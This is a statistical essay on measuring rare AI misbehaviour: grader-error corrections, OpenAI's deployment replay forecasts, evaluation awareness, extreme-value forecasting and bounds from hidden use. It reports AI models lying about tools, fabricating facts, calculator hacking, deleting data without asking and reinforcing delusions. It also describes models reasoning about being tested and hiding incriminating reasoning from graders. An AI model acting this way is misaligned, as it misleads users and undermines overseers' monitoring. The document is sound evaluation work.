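The effect of such mistakes can be calculated. Let θ be the true rate, Se the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. True cases make up a share θ of all conversations, and the grader flags a share Se of them. Non-cases make up 1 − θ, and the grader wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of those. The measured rate p is the sum of the two:

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

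Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its properties when the imperfect test is a language model.

Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the grader's sensitivity is 90%. A million conversations then contain 1,000 cases, and the grader flags 900 of them. The total number flagged also depends on how many of the other 999,000 conversations the grader flags by mistake.

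| Specificity | False alarms | Measured rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,990 | 1.09% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.19% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.10% | 90% |

A grader that is right about 99% of ordinary conversations therefore overstates the rate elevenfold. In the last row, the measured rate equals the true one only because 100 false alarms happen to offset 100 missed cases. Sensitivity matters much less at these rates. If it fell from 90% to 80% in the first row, the measured rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.08%.

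The correction gives the true rate exactly if the specificity is known exactly. In the first row, (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.001. But assuming a specificity of 99.1% would give a corrected rate of 0.21%, and assuming 98.9% would give one slightly below zero. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 human-labelled non-cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing human labels between cases and non-cases in whatever way makes the interval shortest. For this example, the variance formula implies labelling about 330 non-cases for every case, whereas most people would choose to read more cases than non-cases.

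It is usually cheaper to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. The true cases among the flags equal p times the share of flags that are correct, and they also equal θ × Se, so

θ = p × (share of flags that are correct) / Se

A reader who checked 400 flagged conversations from the first row would find about 33 real cases, or 8%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 11%. Multiplying that interval by the share of conversations flagged, 1.09%, gives the real cases the grader caught as 0.06% to 0.12% of all conversations. Estimating the cases it missed requires either an estimate of its sensitivity or a reading of unflagged conversations.

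The Claude study's measured rate of 0.076% includes any false alarms, so the specificity of the whole process must be at least about 99.92%. This is largely due to the screen, because a conversation it drops can't become a false alarm later. However, we can't tell from this limit how many of the roughly 1,140 severe grades are right. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 200 of the conversations that passed the screen as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 would be wrong. A human would have to check 600 non-severe conversations that passed the screen, and find none that Opus had rated severe, to rule out an error rate that high.

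Invented values illustrate how much grading errors could change the estimate. If half of the severe grades are correct and the process catches 70% of true cases, the true rate is 0.054%. If 90% of the grades are correct and the process catches half of true cases, the true rate is 0.137%. The published sampling interval runs from 0.072% to 0.081%, so grading error could matter about ten times as much as sampling error.

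### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity altogether. People grade a random sample of m conversations that the machine grades too, and the average gap between the two serves as the correction:

estimate = machine's rate on all conversations − (1/m) × Σ (machine's grade − human's grade)

Each grade is 1 for a case and 0 otherwise. In the example with 99% specificity, the machine flags 1.09% of a million conversations. People also grade 10,000 of these and find 10 cases, while the machine flags about 109, a gap of 0.99 percentage points. Subtracting that gap from 1.09% gives an estimate of 0.10%. The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the machine is, provided that people grade a random sample and grade it correctly.

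Being right on average isn't enough if the estimate varies wildly, and for rare behaviour it can. A tuned version therefore gives the machine a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine's rate on all conversations − machine's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the machine's grades. Chen and colleagues prove that even the untuned version is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. With the best λ, the estimate is as precise as any method can be when grades are yes or no and the human sample is random.

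The table applies their variance formulas to the same example, with a million machine grades and 10,000 human ones. The entries are standard errors as a percentage of the true rate. They are approximate, since 10,000 random conversations contain only about ten cases.

| Specificity | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned version | Human grades alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 113% | 100% | 30% | 32% |
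| 99.9% | 37% | 33% | 24% | 32% |
| 99.99% | 16% | 14% | 14% | 32% |

At 99% specificity, untuned prediction-powered inference is three times less precise than using the human grades alone. Tuning fixes this, mostly by giving the machine grades very little weight, so a million of them add almost nothing to the 10,000 human grades. At 99.99% specificity, adding the machine grades more than halves the error. A company that wants to do less human grading should therefore first reduce its machine grader's false alarms.

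It can also use the grader to choose what people read, as in the stratified designs of the previous section. In the first row, giving people 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations would cut the standard error from 30% to about 15%, although the unflagged half would usually contain no cases. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) develops a method of this kind for online comments. It uses a language model's scores to direct human raters towards the most informative comments, and the estimate stays unbiased because each comment's chance of selection is known. In simulated audits, the method's intervals were about three quarters as wide as those of a comparable method that samples uniformly.

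### When sensitivity is uncertain or uneven

Known cases are scarce, which makes a grader's sensitivity hard to estimate, just as it makes the behaviour hard to count. If a grader catches 9 of 10 known cases, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the cases it catches then make up 0.09% of conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.16%.

An interval should include this uncertainty, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do it. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether points made by two reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 that were not similar. The team then ran the Rogan–Gladen correction 10,000 times. Each run used a new random draw of papers and new values of sensitivity and specificity,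 which varied as much as chance would make them vary in checks of that size. The interval was the middle 95% of the results.

This approach suits common behaviours. For a behaviour that occurs 0.1% of the time, a check on 94 non-cases would be far too small, because three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The interval would also have left out any uncertainty about specificity if the model had made no mistakes on the 94, because every redraw would have set specificity to exactly 100%.

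*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader with very low sensitivity, which caught only about a fifth of known fault patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is right when the grader's sensitivity to the faults in question is unknown. If it were reliably 20%, 10,000 conversations without a flag would still give an upper limit of 15 per 10,000, five times what the rule of three gives for a perfect grader.

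Averages also hide differences between groups. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of conversations in every language, and a grader catches 90% of cases in English but 45% in other languages. If half of all use is in English and the company corrects all its counts using the 90% figure, it will report a rate of 0.075% overall and wrongly conclude that the behaviour is half as common outside English. Sharma and colleagues checked their grader against a human only in English.

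Uneven false alarms can distort estimates more, as Yue found with 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had labelled for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments without the word "you", but 51% of those that contained it four times or more. Replies deeper in a thread address people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply by Haiku's labels, although it fell slightly by the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction raised this false slope to 2.02 points, because it subtracts the same false-alarm rate at every level, which leaves the slope unchanged, and then divides by Se + Sp − 1, which increases it.

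Measuring the grader's overall agreement with people would not have exposed the problem. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Yue proves that a grader with a kappa of 0.9 on these comments could still show anything from a clear fall to a steep rise.

In dialogues between people and chatbots, Haiku did not show this particular bias. The general problem still matters for the differences between topics in the Claude study, because a grader that misreads emotional language would give more false alarms on relationships than on software. The gap between 8% and under 1% is wide enough that its direction is probably right, but its size depends on the grader's error rate on each topic, which nobody has measured.

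Applying a correction to a new group requires an assumption about what stays the same. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, distinguish two assumptions that can give very different answers. Suppose the grader with 99% specificity flags 1.09% of conversations in one country and twice as many in another. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both countries, as the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes, nearly all the extra flags must be correct, and the true rate in the second country is 1.3%, thirteen times the rate in the first. If instead a flag is equally likely to be correct in both countries, the second country's rate is about 0.19%, not quite double the first's. Nobody can tell from the flags alone which assumption is right, so someone has to label conversations in the second country too. Wu and Resnick found that the choice of assumption matters less when the grader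 is more accurate.

Comparisons between models carry the same risk. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a grader's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, and using a single correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler sensibly recommends reporting J for every model compared, but J is a poor guide for rare behaviour. The grader with 99% specificity has a high J of 0.89, yet 92% of its flags are wrong.

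### What would it take to correct OpenAI's figures?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, or emotional attachment. These estimates face all of the difficulties described above. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. Some users appear in more than one category, so the rates can't be added together.

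In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares this with testing for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI gives the same rate, 1 in 10,000, for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. In the announcement, it does not give the detection system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether the published rates account for the system's errors.

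If they don't, the rates per user are less reliable than the rates per message, because the system has many chances to wrongly flag an active user. Suppose each user sends 50 messages a week, the system wrongly flags 1 message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count the user. False alarms would then make up a tenth of the 0.01% of messages, but they would affect about 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07%.

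The next table uses the short form of the correction to show how the 0.07% figure would change under different assumptions. The values in the first two columns are invented, and the last column assumes 800 million weekly users.

| Flagged users who are true cases | True cases that the system flags | Corrected rate | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.126% | 1,000,000 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.070% | 560,000 |
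| 50% | 80% | 0.044% | 350,000 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.018% | 140,000 |

To choose between these rows, OpenAI would need clinicians to judge a random sample of flagged users and a large random sample of unflagged ones, in several languages and separately for each category. The clinicians would have to judge each user's whole week, because the system's accuracy on single messages doesn't show its accuracy on users. OpenAI would also need to publish the results with the number of users checked, so that others could calculate an interval.

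The announcement reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users showed signs of illness, so this figure bears on how often the model responds badly, not on the accuracy of the 0.07%. If each reply has a correct rating and two clinicians make independent mistakes equally often, this level of agreement means that each is right about 82% to 87% of the time. Kappa depends on how many replies they approve of. At 74% agreement, it is 0.48 if they approve of half and 0.19 if they approve of four fifths. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair. The replies came from difficult conversations, and agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

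Disagreement of this kind limits every method that treats human labels as the truth. Prediction-powered inference estimates how often the human graders would say yes. If they wrongly say yes to 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations, a true rate of 0.1% will be estimated as almost 0.2%, and more labels from the same people won't reveal the error. In Yue's data, among comments without the word "you" that most of the other raters considered harmless, a single crowd rater flagged 6%. Several people should therefore judge each apparent case of a rare behaviour. The human check of the Claude grader relied on one.

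Others have repeated OpenAI's numbers largely without its cautious wording. OpenAI wrote of "potential" suicidal planning or intent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent, and Bentley et al. (2026), in the journal *JMIR AI*, wrote that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a plan or intent. The 1.2 million figure is calculated correctly, but it counts users whom an imperfect system identified, not people with a confirmed intention.

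OpenAI has since published *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, of how well models respond in realistic mental health conversations. Like other test scores, its results can't be used to update the share of users in distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Rates among teenagers may differ considerably from those among adults. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. Applying the old 0.07% to that total gives over 700,000 people, but this assumes that neither the mix of users nor the accuracy of the detection system has changed since October 2025.

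## Can a rate be forecast before a model is released?

A company deciding whether to release a new model has no logs of that model's behaviour with users, but it knows roughly what people will ask, because last month's conversations are a fair guide to next month's. In the weighted sum that defines a rate, it has good estimates of the weights w but still needs p. OpenAI's deployment simulation, made public in June 2026, estimates p by replaying the openings of real past conversations to the new model and grading its next reply.

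### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and the team adds any new kinds to its list. The team then freezes its graders, which are written instructions to a language model, one for each behaviour. The forecast for each behaviour is the share of replies that its grader flags. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the resulting rates with the forecasts.

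Each grader judges one reply at a time, so these rates are per message. They measure how often graders flag a behavior, which may differ from how often it occurs. A grader that misses half of all cases will miss about half in the replay and about half in real use, so the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate. Comparing the two therefore tests how well the replay predicts real use, but not how accurate the graders are.

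The study's 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Of the 20 categories tracked, 11 concern content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate or replies that reinforce a delusion. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's result. GPT-5 was the starting point, which left three releases to predict and gave 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. The team finalized its forecasts before seeing the outcomes only for GPT-5.4. Outsiders without such logs can replay public chats instead, but OpenAI found that this works less well.

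### Forecasts against outcomes

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser tool to do a calculation but behaves as if it were doing a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
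| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common since GPT-5.2, and the replay predicted this increase almost exactly. But calculator hacking was 21 times as common as the replay predicted, and the previous model's rate would have been a much more accurate forecast.

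OpenAI already compared models before release on a set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Where the real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed the test, so the test could not predict a direction. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. A company can't know before a release which rates will change a lot, and over all 27 comparisons the replay's advantage was much smaller, with 20 correct predictions to the hard prompts' 16.

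Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, where 1 would mean that they lie on a straight line. A high correlation is easier to get here because the rates vary widely, from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and a fault that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates.

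The team had publicly registered a plan to test the replay against exactly this naive rule. If a grader flags K of N replies, the score of a forecast p is

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores lower the more probable it made the observed count. The replay scored better than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test gave no evidence that the replay forecasts better than assuming no change. Common behaviours and large misses affect the score most, so three categories dominate the average. The replay did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Without the fabricated facts category, the replay would have had the better average.

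Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the naive rule look worse than it was. With that mistake the p-value was 0.20. They also corrected the estimates from the hard prompts. The replay was still more accurate than those estimates (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

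The replay is most useful for spotting large changes. Its forecast was closer than the naive rule's in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. When the replay predicts a small change, the previous model's rate is probably the better guess.

Replaying conversations may also reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release, though this is only one fairly common fault, found in retrospect. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new faults. With about 700,000 conversations, a new fault in 2.9 of every 100,000 replies would produce 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. The team concluded that GPT-5.4 had no new fault that common, but this assumes that the audit detects every fault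 with at least ten cases.

### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate in own replay) × (rate in own replay / forecast)

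The first factor isolates the effect of the replay environment by comparing the same model on the same mix of conversations. The second keeps the environment fixed and changes only the conversations. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so most of the 21-fold miss came from the environment. The team suspects that it had generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem it says it has since fixed. Chance is unlikely to explain the miss. If the forecast used about 200,000 replayed messages, it rested on some three cases, and sampling error would put its upper limit near 4 per 100,000, well below the observed 35.

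OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. OpenAI now reduces the error caused by faults in the replay environment by comparing replays of two models, since a fault affects both. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the models released that July, forecasts 40% more forbidden sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of them, than from GPT-5.5, with both figures taken from replayed GPT-5.5 conversations. When OpenAI replayed those conversations to GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned conduct. However, a forecast is only another pre-release test unless it can be checked against what happened, and OpenAI had changed the replay too much to check its earlier forecasts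 for GPT-5.5 fairly.

The real rate also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, weekly rates within a release varied more than the rate changed from one model to the next. Changes between models exceeded those within a release only among the categories with the largest variation. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's updates to its models' standing instructions rather than from users. In either case, a rate for GPT-5.2 is incomplete without a date. The GPT-5.4 rates in the table cover 12 to 26 March 2026, and another fortnight might have given noticeably different ones. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although their own forecasts used a longer period.

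Replaying a single reply has a further weakness for behaviours that build up slowly, because the previous model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation. A more flattering new model may lead users further into a false belief over twenty exchanges, but the replay tests it only on conversations that users had with the less flattering model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several exchanges did not meaningfully improve the estimates. However, the forecasts for reinforcing delusions and for emotional reliance were both too low, which is consistent with this weakness but could also have been caused by other errors.

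### Replaying work with tools

Coding-agent sessions are harder to replay than chats, because the agent's next action depends on files, web services and the results of earlier commands. Reconstructing these exactly is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage the company wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared each real run with its simulated version and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would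 mean the judge could not tell them apart.

The figure has been lower with newer models and a newer judge, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some evidence suggests the forecasts are still useful. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff began using the model. The original run helps the simulator less when the new model takes a very different path, so the method is probably weakest where behaviour has changed most.

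### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can distort p in a way that reweighting can't correct. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test, and they searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. They also searched for metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI notes that a model's reasoning can mix up "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

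| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The first row shows whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of its false alarms in real use came from conversations where people were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork. On all three measures, the replay is much closer to real use than to a traditional test.

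The two rates may be lower in the replay because it gives models fewer reasons to suspect a test. A reply in the online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and that these are less common in a replay without simulated tools. If so, the replay also leaves out some of the situations in which models are most likely to misbehave.

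The results for a newer model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's own tendency to reason about being tested. The safety organisation Apollo Research found such reasoning in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs in purpose-built tests, depending on how long the model reasoned.

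In the same replay, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This makes it less likely that Astra was behaving well only for the test, but a model can suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning. The grader may also miss more of Astra's misconduct, because it judges largely from that reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there. If the grader caught Astra's cases a little less than half as often as Sol's, that would account for the whole difference.

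### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A replay can only count failures that occur in it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a test has not yet produced. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that gets a safe reply once may get an unsafe one on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the share of replies to a given prompt that show the behaviour its elicitation probability. Even when every observed reply is safe, some prompts are more likely than others to get an unsafe one, and the researchers use the riskiest prompts to estimate what a much larger set would contain.

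Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n reaches or exceeds, which is roughly the worst to expect among n prompts. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small observations, suggests that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

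where a is negative. At Q(n) this share is 1/n by definition, so the left side equals −ln n. Solving for ψ and converting back gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ, where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in 10,000 replies, and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 1,000. If Q is the worst prompt's failure rate, this tenfold increase in prompts lowers −ln Q by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more tenfold increases, each lowering it by another quarter, give 5.18 and 3.89. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail in about 2% of replies, although nobody has tested that many. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

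The result describes the worst prompt, or the chance of at least one failure, rather than an average rate. For n prompts with one reply each, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i. If the failure is giving instructions for making a poison gas, this chance may matter more than the rate. The method can also estimate the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, which is closer to a rate.

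For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. For two Claude models and their base versions, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, the figure was 72%, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold. The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been wrong by over three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest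 ten.

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so most of these experiments instead calculated the model's probability of producing one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that did sample whole replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the model would fail in more than half of its replies to the worst prompt. Another test covered power-seeking and similar choices by a model given many different instructions. The predicted worst case was off by 0.05 on average, but the choices came from artificial multiple-choice questions, which may be weak evidence about open-ended work.

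These forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that the shape of the extreme tail can be estimated from the ten riskiest prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test a change in the kind of prompts or an extrapolation of more than three orders of magnitude. A developer could come closer to meeting the first assumption by measuring elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use, but they did not try it.

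### Very rare failures and new kinds of use

OpenAI does not expect the replay in its experiments to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times daily. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which would lower the limit if the risky conversations can be screened for. Extrapolation can estimate rarer behaviours when many prompts carry a small risk that rises steadily towards the riskiest prompts. If a failure needs one unusual trigger that no test prompt resembles, the ten highest scores give no information about it.

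A larger sample of old conversations doesn't help forecast rates for new kinds of use. People change what they ask when a model becomes more capable or gains a new tool, and attackers adapt to whatever it refuses. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI added dots, which are agents that run all the time, to its products based on GPT-6 Astra. Past chats contain little evidence of what people will ask such an agent to do while they are away, so its first real rates have to come from monitoring after release.

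## How wrong can an estimate be when part of the population is hidden?

Even after a release, a company can sample only the use that it records and is allowed to examine. It often knows roughly how much use it can't sample. It can't know how much the rate of a behavior differs in that hidden use without examining it, but it can calculate how much error any plausible difference would cause in its estimate.

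### What the company studies leave out

Williams and colleagues filtered their ChatGPT data heavily, leaving out temporary chats, business accounts and the API, among other things. They also studied only the Thinking versions of the GPT-5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. This limits how far some of the rates apply to other models. For example, they count a reply as a fabricated fact when it presents something as true although the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't. That definition doesn't work for a model that answers without writing out its reasoning.

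Sharma and colleagues studied only consumer chats with Claude, and privacy restrictions limited them to looking at each transcript separately. If Claude slightly strengthens a false belief in each of 20 separate chats, a grader that sees one chat at a time may rate every one as mild.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep prompts and replies after answering, so there is no log to sample. AI companies also use their own models internally, sometimes before release, and may offer a model only to selected customers.

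Whether these gaps make an estimate too high or too low depends on the behaviour. The table compares the rate in each kind of hidden use with the rate in visible consumer chats, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Hidden use | Reinforcing a delusion | Falsely claiming to have finished a task |
|---|---|---|
| People who opt out of data use | Unclear, perhaps higher if they discuss more sensitive matters | Probably similar |
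| Temporary chats | Unclear, since subjects may be more delicate but chats shorter | Probably similar or lower |
| Business accounts | Lower | Probably higher, because tasks are longer |
| API | From almost zero to much higher, depending on the product | Higher where the product is an agent |
| Coding agents | Much lower | Higher |
| Chats with attachments | Unclear | Higher, since a model can claim to have read a whole file |
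| Zero-retention customers | Probably lower, if most are businesses | Unclear |
| Internal use | Lower | Probably higher |
| Models for selected customers | Probably lower | Unclear |

The Claude study gives some support for the middle column, because disempowerment potential was much rarer in conversations about software than in those about relationships. If business and coding use resembles the software conversations, the published rates are higher than the rates across all use of Claude.

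Leaving out the same traffic probably makes estimates of how often AI systems make false claims about finished work too low. Williams and colleagues note that a coding agent's session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

API use is the hardest to classify because developers see little of how other companies use their models in products, which is one of the gaps that Rao and colleagues describe. One customer may use a model to sort invoices and another to run a companion app.

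### Bounds on the overall rate

Let c be coverage, v the rate in visible use and h the rate in hidden use. Then

overall rate = c × v + (1 − c) × h

The logs give v, and records of total volume give c, but neither contains any information about h. Horowitz and Manski (1995) analysed the same problem in surveys where some people don't answer. They showed that the available answers still limit the result to a range. Except in special cases, getting a single figure requires assumptions that nobody can test with those answers.

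With no assumptions, h, the rate among hidden conversations, could be anything from 0 to 1. If coverage is 60% and the visible rate is 0.1%, the overall rate is at least 0.6 × 0.1% = 0.06%, if no hidden conversation shows the behaviour, and at most 0.06% + 40% = 40.06%, if every hidden conversation does. The gap between these bounds always equals the hidden share, here 40 percentage points, so grading another million visible conversations would not reduce it. The statistician William Cochran worked out bounds of this kind in the 1950s but abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful.

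The lower bound is more useful than the upper one. If a company can see 60% of the population, the overall rate must be at least 60% of the visible rate, because the visible cases count towards the total whatever happens in the hidden part. A company that uses the visible rate as its estimate can therefore overstate the overall rate by a factor of at most 1.67, but it could understate the rate of a rare behaviour by a factor of hundreds.

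Hidden conversations are very unlikely to all show the behaviour, so it makes sense to limit the hidden rate, h. If h is within a factor of five of the visible rate, it lies between 0.02% and 0.5%. The overall rate then lies between 0.06% + 0.4 × 0.02% = 0.068% and 0.06% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 0.26%. The next table gives the range for other levels of coverage and other limits on h, again with a visible rate of 0.1%.

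| Coverage | Hidden rate within 2 times | Within 5 times | Within 20 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.095–0.11% | 0.092–0.14% | 0.091–0.29% | 0.09–10.1% |
| 60% | 0.08–0.14% | 0.068–0.26% | 0.062–0.86% | 0.06–40.1% |
| 30% | 0.065–0.17% | 0.044–0.38% | 0.034–1.43% | 0.03–70.0% |
| 10% | 0.055–0.19% | 0.028–0.46% | 0.015–1.81% | 0.01–90.0% |

In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), Manski writes that inference always requires assumptions as well as data. A company that publishes 0.1% as the rate for all use has assumed that the hidden rate equals the visible one, which is a much stronger assumption than that the two are within a factor of five. If the company also publishes the range, readers can see how much the estimate depends on that assumption and substitute their own.

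A factor of five needs some justification because rates for different topics in the Claude study differ more than eightfold. If the hidden use is mostly of one kind, five may be too small. It is better to set a separate limit for each kind of hidden use.

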